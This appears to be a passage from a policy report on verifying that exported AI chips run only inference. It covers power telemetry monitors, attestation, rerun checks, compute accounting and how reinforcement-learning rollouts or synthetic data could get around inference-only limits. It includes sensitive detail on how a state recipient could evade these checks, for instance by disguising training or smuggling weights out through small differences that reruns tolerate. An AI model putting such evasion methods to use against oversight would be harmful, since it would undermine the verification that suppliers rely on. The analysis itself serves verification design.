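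However, inspectors have to record every permitted workload in advance. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A monitor based on recordings from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. A recipient that switched to new models every few months would probably need the inspectors back each time. The inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody trains during the recording, because otherwise the monitor could accept training as normal.

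One power meter for a whole building would be much simpler to guard and maintain than a separate probe on each of 10,000 chips, and some evidence suggests that training would be visible in its readings. Rahman and Tajdari point to POLCA, by Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023), which found that in Microsoft's Azure data centers, inference draws less power than training and has different power patterns.

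*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the use of a power meter to detect training. In the simulation, the chips in a large training run pause about once a second to exchange gradients, and their power draw falls by roughly 30% each time. The detection program tracks these pauses even when their frequency changes. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, which modest equipment can do.

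Against the most effective disguise, the program missed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods but still caught 87% of the runs within a day. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more computing, a large increase that a state might still accept.

Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements, but they had to build the model of inference themselves and could not check it against a real data center. Their program detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, and a group of servers that only reads prompts or works through a large batch of documents could produce a similar rhythm. Equipment that smooths a building's power draw to help the electricity grid could hide the rhythm from the meter, and inspectors would then need another meter closer to the chips.

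### False alarms across 10,000 chips

Suppose that a recipient has 10,000 chips, all running inference, and that Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate applies to them. In any 30-second window, the monitor would wrongly flag about 306 chips. If 100 of the chips were training instead, it would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 others, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

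The inspectors would have to wait for several flags before acting. Kimpson's monitor, for example, raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive windows. The first three rows of the table apply different alarm rules to the 3.06% rate and assume that errors in different windows are independent. The last row scales up Kimpson's own result, one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. Nobody seems to have published the cost of following up an alarm, so the table assumes that an analyst spends 15 minutes on each one at $100 an hour.

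| Rule | False alarms per day | Cost of review per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged window | 880,000 | $22 million |
| Three of five windows | 1,600 | $40,000 |
| Ten of 20 windows | One in 19 years | Almost nothing |
| Kimpson's monitor | 27,000 | $680,000 |

The third rule looks ideal. Even if the monitor recognized disguised training in only 43% of windows, the rule would detect it in about a third of ten-minute periods and would have a roughly 90% chance of detecting it within an hour.

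However, real errors are not independent, because a job that resembles training keeps resembling it for as long as it runs. When Kimpson applied one of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to new recordings, the classifier flagged every window of prompt reading as training. In the worst case, the monitor would flag the same 306 chips all day, and waiting longer would not clear them. The inspectors could examine those jobs once and approve them, but new models or new serving software could cause more false alarms.

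Visits would cost more than desk reviews. Under the second rule, if one alarm in a hundred led to a $5,000 site visit, visits would cost about $80,000 a day, or $29 million a year. At Kimpson's false-alarm rate, desk reviews alone would cost about $250 million a year, not far below the price of the chips at $30,000 each. That rate is very rough because it is based on a single false alarm.

A supplier that worries only about frontier models can save most of this money by ignoring small groups of chips. For instance, it could investigate only when at least 500 chips that exchange data appear to have been training for days. Five hundred H100s would need about a year to match the training run of Llama 3 70B, so the supplier would accept that some training well below the frontier goes undetected.

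The building-wide meter would also raise far fewer false alarms, because there is only one. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a test that accumulated evidence over a day gave three false alarms in 2,000 days. When the meter raised an alarm, a supplier could use the chip readings to decide where to look. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself show a violation. The recipient would need an agreed chance to explain the alarm before the supplier cut off any chips, since its hospitals might depend on them.

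## Attesting and recomputing the declared workload

A telemetry classifier detects signs of training in a chip's behavior. A supplier could instead require the recipient to declare what its chips run, and check that they run only the declared model. Any undeclared work would be a violation, so the supplier would not have to anticipate every way of disguising training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two things the supplier has to establish: that the declared work took place as described, and that the chips did no other large-scale work. The supplier can gather evidence through attestation, in which the chips sign statements about their own software, and through recomputation, in which the supplier reruns some of the declared work on a computer it trusts. Neither method prevents the recipient from using the outputs to train models elsewhere.

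### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes too, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The process that Ruiloba Portilla (2025) describes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* works roughly as follows:

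1. The manufacturer puts a secret private key in the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. The key and a small piece of startup code form the root of trust, which everyone has to take on faith.
2. When the chip starts, the startup code hashes the next program, records the hash in protected storage and hands over control. That program does the same for the one after it. This is measured boot, and it can continue up to the software that serves the model.
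3. The supplier's computer, called the verifier, sends the chip a new random number, as it would for signed telemetry. The chip signs this number and the recorded hashes with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

A related feature, secure boot, stops the chip from starting software that lacks an approved signature. Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot only needs a public key that nobody can overwrite, so it has no secret to protect. Attestation is more fragile, since anyone who extracts the private key can forge the chip's reports.

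### What current chips can and cannot attest

Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts needed for attestation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the chip has keys fused in at the factory, checks the signature on its firmware, and produces signed reports that a protected part of the server's main processor verifies. Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, which lets cloud customers process data on rented machines without the provider seeing it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

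The GPU's report shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not which model it is running. The weights reach the GPU through the main processor, so the supplier also needs a report from that processor, covering the software that hashes the weights as it loads them. Large models also need several GPUs, and in April 2025 confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several chips. Nvidia has advertised that support for its newer generations, which would cover a server or a rack but not necessarily a whole data center.

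Attestation can also be incomplete. A valid report about one server doesn't show what the server beside it is doing, or what the same server did an hour later. Owners can often switch off secure boot. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a permanent count of the statements it has signed, so that the verifier would notice if the recipient withheld one.

These features also have security weaknesses. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. They add that leading AI chips lack a separate security module, and that manufacturers can't repair flaws in permanent circuits after delivery. Confidential computing mainly protects a customer from a cloud provider, but a state that owns the chip can spend years attacking it. A supplier therefore shouldn't treat today's signed reports as strong evidence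 against a determined recipient.

### Allow-lists

A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to tell from arbitrary code whether a job is the declared one, because the recipient could disguise weights as ordinary data. An allow-list avoids most of this problem because the supplier examines a few programs in advance and the chips run only those.

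An entry on the list might name the weights of Llama 3 70B, one version of the serving software, and one type of server with eight H20s. The server would load the software and weights only if their hashes matched the entry. The approved software would contain no code for a backward pass and offer no way to add any. The supplier would have to check this carefully, because software that could run the user's own programs would make the list useless. AI agents that write and run code would have to run it on ordinary computers outside the approved servers.

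The list would need constant maintenance because every update to the serving software, even a bug fix, changes the software's hash. With five models, three server types and monthly updates, the supplier would have to approve 180 entries a year. A hospital that fine-tuned a model would also need approval for the new weights. A slow supplier could hold back the recipient's AI services without formally refusing anything, so an agreement should set deadlines for approval.

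### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that could enforce such a list. They would put each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check it, encrypt it, and sign statements about it. If anybody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

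For inference-only sharing, the guarantee processor would hold the allow-list and let only approved weights through. Scher and Thiergart suggest it could also save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. A change in the weights between two snapshots would be strong evidence of training. The comparison would also have to cover the rest of the memory to catch fine-tuning that trains only an adapter.

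Petrie and colleagues also propose protecting the supplier's models by encrypting them so that only particular devices can decrypt them. The recipient could then use a model privately in its own buildings but could not copy the weights or fine-tune them elsewhere. The supplier could therefore offer better models than it would be willing to release openly.

Nobody has built a device of this kind that would withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

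### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing is a weaker form of control that needs only firmware and a secure key. The chip needs a signed license from the supplier and slows to 1% of its normal speed when the license expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to a product Intel already sells that lets customers pay to unlock processor features. The paper also describes a sturdier design by Petrie with 10,000 separate locks on each chip. At 40,000 transistors each, the locks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

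A license of this kind lets a chip run any workload until the license expires. The supplier would renew it only if inspections or monitoring had found nothing wrong, so the license's length limits how much training a customer could do before the supplier could refuse renewal. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often a device might need a firmware update to keep working. If licenses also lasted three months, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do about 3 × 10^25 operations within one license, more than GPT-4's training run took. To prevent a run the size of Llama 3 70B's from finishing within one license on the same chips, licenses could last no more than 18 days.

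### Rerunning a sample

Recomputation does not require the supplier to trust the chips that did the work. A network tap records what enters and leaves the data center. The verifier then picks some records at random, runs the same prompts through the declared model on trusted hardware, and compares the answers. Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires operators to declare their workloads and lets the treaty's technical body arrange reruns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds reruns of declared work in only three.

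*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed design for the tap. The device hashes everything that crosses the data center's boundary and gives the verifier only the hashes, while the recipient stores the data. When the verifier challenges a hash, the recipient must produce the matching data for a rerun in a secure facility. It can't substitute other data because the hash would differ.

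The sample can be small. If a fraction p of the records are false, a random sample of k records includes at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a sample of 3,200 records, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a recipient that falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are in total. Suppose again that a country serves 100 billion tokens a day with Llama 3 70B, in records of 1,000 tokens each. The sample would contain 3.2 million tokens, and one server with eight H100s could rerun it in a few minutes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that the verifier can process a finished answer all at once, like a prompt, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

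A mathematical proof that the model produced the answer would remove the need for trusted hardware, but such proofs are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer would take about a month.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU may change the order of its additions depending on how many users it is serving. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then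 changes too.

Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that different GPU types can also give different results from the same model, prompt and random seed.

One solution is to make the arithmetic exactly repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) does this so that a checker can test whether two outputs are identical. The checker needs the same chip architecture as the original computation. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released software that makes inference repeatable in a large production model, supposedly with little loss of speed. Baker and colleagues suggest using integers, which a computer can add in any order without changing the result.

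The other solution is to allow for small differences. When a model generates text, it gives each possible token a score, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the token with the highest total. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, so the noise is the same. For each token in the answer, the verifier measures how far that token's total falls below the highest total in its own calculation. This gap is zero if they chose the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens. A different model produces larger and more frequent gaps, and the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

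The published results use AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen false batch as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

| What the operator changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Compressed the model to 4 bits | AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens |
| The same, when the operator also sends compressed internal values | AUC above 0.999 with 2 tokens |
| Used a wrong seed, a compressed cache or slightly more randomness with Llama 3.1 8B | Reliable detection within a few thousand tokens |
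| Used slightly more randomness with Qwen3-30B, when honest operators may use A100s or H200s | Harder to tell from honest variation |

These are good results, because compressing a model changes it much less than replacing it does. Compression also matters to the supplier because a recipient could serve a compressed version of the declared model and use the freed chips for training. The last row is a reason to name the server type in the allow-list, because the test worked about as well for Qwen3-30B as for the Llama model when the operator and the verifier both used H200s.

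False alarms should also be much easier to resolve than with telemetry. If a batch looks suspicious, the verifier can rerun more of that server's answers, and an honest server's rounding errors should average out.

### What could still leave the data center

A tap at the boundary makes a secretly trained model hard to use, because its answers would fail a rerun, but it does not stop the training inside the building. The recipient would have to smuggle the weights out, and could try to hide them in the small differences between the original answers and the rerun that the verifier tolerates.

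Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs each generate 2,000 tokens per second and together could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a terabyte in less than three days. A recipient with 10,000 such GPUs could leak 2 megabits per second, enough to copy out a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters in about three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leak, so it is worth some loss of speed. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built or tested the device. Guards would also have to make sure that no other connection leaves the building.

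### Accounting for the rest of the chips

Every sampled answer could match while half of the chips secretly train a model. The verifier therefore has to check that the declared work explains all the time the chips were available. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version,

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work can use.

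Suppose 1,000 H100s serve the 100 billion tokens a day. That takes 1.4 × 10^22 operations a day, about 8% of what the chips could do at full 8-bit speed. If 8% is the best possible utilization for this service, the declaration accounts for all 1,000 chips. But if the recipient's engineers reach 16%, they need only 500 chips, and the other 500 could repeat the training run of Llama 3 70B in about a year. If the verifier assumes 16% as a precaution, an honest recipient that reaches only 8% will seem to have 500 unexplained chips. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help honest operators reach the expected efficiency, but some margin of error would remain.

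Power readings can narrow the margin, because a monitor like Kimpson's could flag chips whose electrical pattern doesn't fit the declaration. The 5.9% limit on hidden work that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated for the A100 already assumes reruns. If it also held for 10,000 H100s, the recipient could hide the equivalent of 590 chips, enough to repeat the Llama run in about ten months. Such accounting could rule out a secret frontier run, but not one of moderate size.

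The recipient could also pad its declaration with inference it never ran. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier look for duplicated work and ask for intermediate results that are hard to produce without running the model.

A national service also needs spare chips for busy hours. At other times, the recipient could switch them off under the inspectors' cameras and meters, or keep their memory full of random data, as in the test by Monfared and colleagues. It could also give them declared work that can wait, such as translating archives overnight, though this would use more electricity.

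None of this covers chips in buildings the supplier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous training needs fewer chips, hidden capacity will be the first thing to become impossible to verify. They cite an estimate in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A supplier can list and inspect the chips it delivered, but a recipient might also buy chips from someone else.

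### How the layers support one another

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors combined with reruns, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle check the whole agreement, and each has different weaknesses. For example, a flaw in the chip's security would not affect a power meter, and an engineer who helped exploit that flaw might tell an inspector.

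If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because a state would plan its violation with all three layers in mind. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification is only as strong as its weakest part. For example, perfect reruns would help little if nobody checked for undeclared work.

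They expect that a capable state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their reliability is uncertain, and AI may reduce the number of people who know enough to report a violation.

### What exists and what would take years

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many sites. Some parts of such a verification system are much closer to use than others.

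| Part | Readiness | New AI chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on site | Usable now | No |
| Attestation for cloud customers | On sale | No, for recent chips |
| Attestation that withstands a state | Needs research | Probably |
| Boundary tap | Designed; a small team could build a demonstration in a few months | No |
| Reruns in a facility both sides trust | Methods tested; facility not built | No |
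| Guarantee processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate | No |
| Controls built into the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely | Yes |

If chipmakers started on the built-in controls now, they would become widespread sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A supplier could have the controls in place sooner, because it needs them only in the chips it exports, not in every chip in the world. Replacing chips already in use would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

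A supplier that wanted an agreement within two years would therefore have to rely mainly on taps, reruns, power meters and inspectors. This combination would be intrusive, but it could work with the chips that recipients already own.

### When neither side trusts the other

The recipient would let a foreign government attach devices to computers that process medical records and state secrets. It has reason to fear that the devices could copy data or shut down the service. The supplier fears that the recipient will open the devices, replace them with copies or steal their keys.

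Baker and colleagues recommend a simple, open design for the monitoring devices, which both sides examine. The recipient could take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions, and the supplier could inspect others for signs of tampering. The AI chips are harder to check. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique sufficient to verify a chip's manufacture against a highly capable adversary.

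The proposed tap therefore has no processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fiber that carries the hashes to the verifier, so the recipient also gets a copy and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result or use it to send a hidden message.

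Reruns need a place where the supplier's computers can safely process the recipient's data. Baker and colleagues propose that the supplier provide and operate the computers, while the recipient controls the building around them and limits what leaves to a little information, such as "match" or "mismatch". Harack and colleagues consider putting a mutually verified data center on neutral territory. A recipient might object to sending medical records abroad, but the facility could instead be in the recipient's own country, because the sample is small enough to rerun on a few servers.

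The fear of shutdown is harder to resolve because the supplier's power to withhold a license makes enforcement possible but also endangers the recipient. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could control the rules together, so that no single government could switch off another's hospitals. They also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, which could protect basic services even during a dispute. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which the recipient issues its own licenses and the supplier only observes them. The supplier would learn about a violation but could not stop the chips remotely, so it would have to respond in another way, such as withholding the next shipment.

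## Training that consists mostly of inference

Slow chips, capped networks and power monitors work best against pretraining, in which every chip computes gradients. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Most of the computation in large reinforcement-learning runs is inference, so a recipient could run the practice on inference-only chips and the learning on a much smaller number of its own chips.

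### The reinforcement-learning loop

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) divides each round of reinforcement learning into four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Kind of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The current model attempts each task several times | Inference |
| Score | A program checks each attempt, or another model grades it | Ordinary computing, or inference |
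| Update | The trainer, a separate group of chips in many systems, runs forward and backward passes over the attempts and changes the weights | Training |
| Synchronize | The trainer sends the new weights to the generating machines | Data transfer |

The generating machines run the same serving software as a public chatbot. Each attempt at a task is called a rollout, and the trainer updates the model by comparing rollouts for the same task. If the model gets a math problem right in 4 of 16 attempts, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. In a common method called GRPO, each right attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

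The MAI-Thinking-1 technical report (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a system that tries each task 16 times, then generates another 128 attempts only if the success rate falls within a chosen range. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, each one's value relative to the group average is zero. These attempts contribute nothing to training, although they take as much compute to generate as any others.

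### How much of the work is generation

Published figures for the share of generation use different measures. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) counted arithmetic operations, and Microsoft AI counted chips. Gholipour and colleagues, *PEARL* (2026) and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured time.

| System | Measure | Share spent on generation |
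|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 32 billion parameters | Operations | 82% |
| MAI-Thinking-1, largest run | Chips | 84% (4,096 of 4,864) |
| An 8-billion-parameter model fixing software, in *PEARL* | Time | 82%, with four times as many chips for generation as for training |
| Tests by Gholipour and colleagues on production-style requests | Time | 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model, in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* | Time | 13% |

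Other large systems fall near the top of this range. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) cites ratios of 3.9 to 5.4 chips used for generation for each chip used for training, and *ReFlow* (2026) cites generation as about 80% of training time. The 13% comes from a small model in a laboratory test, so it is a poor guide to frontier runs, but it shows that the share depends on the work. Long answers, hard problems and many-step tasks that use software tools all raise the share.

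Generation accounted for 82% of the operations in INTELLECT-2, even though training takes three times as many operations per token as inference. If the trainer had learned once from every generated token, generation would have accounted for only a quarter. The 82% share implies roughly 13 generated tokens for each token the trainer used. INTELLECT-2 kept generating attempts until it had a full batch of problems with mixed results, and discarded the rest. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share to rise as models attempt harder problems, because they will succeed less often.

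### Rollouts from distant machines

INTELLECT-2 was the first large test of whether the machines that generate text for training could belong to strangers and be far from the machines that update the weights. The company Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Volunteers around the world, some using consumer graphics cards, generated attempts at 285,000 math and programming tasks, while a central cluster updated the weights. The experiments took two weeks. In each round, the cluster sent out 62 GB of new weights, which took 14 minutes on average. The volunteers' machines sent back text and short cryptographic proofs that they had used the right model.

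The resulting model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run is therefore good evidence that distant machines can do most of the computation, but it gives little indication of how much a recipient would gain from such training.

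Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor, is stronger evidence of the gain. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, says that training started from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts in data centers in the United States and Europe. These data centers had no direct connection to the training cluster and fetched new weights from ordinary cloud storage. In Cursor's own tests, the model's score on a set of real programming tasks rose from 36.0 to 61.3, though some of the gain came from further pretraining on code. Fireworks now sells this arrangement as a service, with customers keeping their own trainer and renting the inference.

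The machines can even be of different kinds. Fanucci and El Hassani trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 11 days on rollouts from 161 accounts, whose owners chose their own chips and number formats. These differences slightly change which tokens a model picks, and training on the wrong tokens can gradually make the model worse. For each token, the trainer therefore works out which token its own model would have picked with the same random numbers, and trains on that token instead. It had to replace only 1.2% of tokens, and the model improved on all eight tests it had not trained on.

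### How old the generating model can be

When generation and weight updates alternate, most chips sit idle until the slowest rollout finishes. In asynchronous training, the generating machines keep working while the trainer updates the weights, so some rollouts come from an older version of the model. The lag is the number of updates the trainer has made since that version.

A large lag harms learning because the rollouts show what the old model would do, and the new one might do something else. The trainer can weight each token according to how likely the new model is to choose it, but this correction becomes unreliable as the two versions diverge.

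Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned as well with lags of up to four steps as with no lag. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended limit of eight steps in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). INTELLECT-2 itself used weights at least two rounds old. Each round took about 22 minutes, so the generating model was usually about 45 minutes behind.

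Developers can also reduce the lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates lag that builds up during an attempt from lag that builds up while a finished attempt waits for the trainer. Cursor reduced the first kind by letting machines switch to new weights mid-attempt.

Only some asynchronous systems put generating and updating on separate chips. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that requires separate groups of chips when the two jobs run at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports asynchronous training for nearly all of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning tasks, but on chips that alternate between the two jobs. A recipient that wanted to use inference-only chips would have to choose the design with separate chips, which is already widely available.

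Sending out the new weights also takes much less data than it used to. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights do not change in a typical update. In this format, a change has to be at least about 1/256 of the weight's size to register, and most changes in reinforcement learning are smaller. The trainer's more precise copy accumulates these small changes until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit weights. Sending only the weights that changed cuts an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the receiving machine gets exactly the same weights. Cursor's updates for its trillion-parameter model were "a handful of gigabytes".

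### A run that is 80% generation

Suppose a reinforcement-learning run would keep 5,000 H100s busy for 30 days, with 80% of the chip time going to generation. In principle, the recipient could move all of the generation to inference-only hardware, which would free 4,000 H100s. The recipient would still need 1,000 chips that can train. Without the inference-only hardware, the run would take 150 days on those 1,000 chips.

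If generation takes a share g of a training run's chip time, a recipient that moves generation to inference-only compute can do a run 1 ÷ (1 − g) times as large on the training chips it owns.

| Share of generation | Training hardware still needed | Increase in the size of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87% | 1.15 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 20% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times |

The training chips must also have enough memory to hold the model's training state. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, that takes about 134 chips with 80 GB each, so 1,000 would be plenty. Microsoft AI's largest run used 768 chips to update the model's weights. A recipient with that many unrestricted chips of the same kind, and a large inference service from the supplier, could attempt a run of similar size.

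However, the 80% applies only to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes a tenth of all the compute that goes into a model, moving the generation elsewhere saves 8% of the total, and if it takes half, 40%. The recipient also still needs a pretrained model. It can start from an open model, as Cursor did, but then the quality of open models limits how good its final model can be.

### Text that one model writes to train another

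A served model can also produce training material, known as synthetic data, for a different model. It might rewrite web pages more clearly, solve problems step by step, or pick out the best documents from a large collection. ChinaTalk describes a feedback loop in which reasoning models write data that improves the next base model, which developers then turn into a better reasoning model.

Microsoft AI used models to prepare its training material. Models wrote 130,000 practice tasks set in more than 150 simulated workplaces, such as travel agencies and warehouses. Other AI agents turned real software changes into programming exercises, about 266,000 of which passed automatic checks. Microsoft AI also trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning, collected their best rollouts, and used these to train a single model that combined their skills.

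Synthetic datasets for pretraining are larger still. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which models wrote 1.9 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on it scored 5 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although better filtering of the real text probably contributed too. A national service that generates 100 billion tokens a day could produce 1.9 trillion in 19 days.

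The clearest evidence of the benefit comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek reports that the fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a Qwen model of the same size that it trained by reinforcement learning instead scored 47%. In Jaghouar and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned model scored 69.9 and R1, which is about 20 times larger, scored 78.6.

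Training on such data can be very cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the trainer went through them twice, the training took

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 operations,

about one four-thousandth of the training run for Llama 3 70B. One server with eight H100s could do that in about six days. The expensive part was training R1 in the first place, and a recipient that can already run a strong model does not have to pay for that again.

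A model trained to imitate another usually ends up somewhat weaker, so this method mostly helps a recipient catch up with the model it is running. On tasks with answers that a program can check, the method can sometimes produce a model better than the served one. The recipient can generate many solutions to a hard problem and keep only the correct ones, which are better training data than the served model's typical answers.

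### Changing weights without a backward pass

Some methods train a model using forward passes alone. In zeroth-order fine-tuning, the chip adds a small random change to all the weights and measures the model's error, then subtracts the same change from the original weights and measures again. If w is the original weights, z the random direction and ε the size of the change, the slope of the error L in that direction is approximately

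[L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] ÷ 2ε.

The chip then moves the weights a short way along z, in whichever direction reduces the error.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested a fine-tuning method that uses only forward passes on models with up to 66 billion parameters. The method needs hardly more memory than inference, so it could fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB chip, where ordinary fine-tuning could handle only 2.7 billion parameters. On many tasks the results were about as good. Each step takes little compute, but the method needs far more steps because each one measures only one random direction out of billions.

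Evolution strategies test many random changes to a model's weights in each round and move the weights toward the changes that scored best. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) used 30 variants per round on models with up to 8 billion parameters and outperformed two standard reinforcement-learning methods on an arithmetic puzzle. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) used random changes with a simpler structure so that a chip can test many variants together, and reached up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference.

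So far these methods are useful mainly for adjusting models that already work. Nobody seems to have pretrained a large language model with them, and the noise in each measurement makes that unlikely to become efficient soon. They matter to a supplier because they need no backward pass and very little communication, which removes two of the differences between training and inference. Machines that start with the same weights and random numbers can recreate one another's changes, so they only have to exchange scores of a few bytes each.

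### What this does to each kind of limit

Chip limits do little to stop developers from generating rollouts or synthetic data, because chips like the H20 generate text quickly. These chips process prompts slowly, but this would delay AI agents less than one might expect, because stored results can replace much of that processing. Microsoft AI reports that its system could reuse stored results for 97 to 98% of its agents' input.

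A hard-wired chip can't run the changing model that reinforcement learning requires, unless the changes are confined to an adapter. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to an adapter alone, and forward-only methods could even adjust one on the chip itself. This gives the supplier another reason to require signed adapters. The chip would still be an excellent source of synthetic data, though only within the abilities of its one model.

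Machines that generate rollouts exchange no gradients, so a bandwidth cap mainly slows the delivery of new weights. At 1 MB/s, INTELLECT-2's full 62 GB of weights would take 17 hours to arrive. If an update were a hundred times smaller, as Miahi and Belilovsky's results suggest, it would take about ten minutes, less than half of one round. An update of a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model would take an hour or more, so the cap might still slow a frontier run. A link with fast inbound and slow outbound traffic would remove that obstacle. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their cap may not work against reinforcement learning and leave the question to future work.

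Telemetry might detect the weight updates, even though it can't distinguish rollouts from ordinary service. The developers of Miles write that their generating machines have to pause only to install new weights, and an ordinary service would have no reason to install new weights every few minutes. Nobody seems to have tested a monitor for these pauses or for forward-only training.

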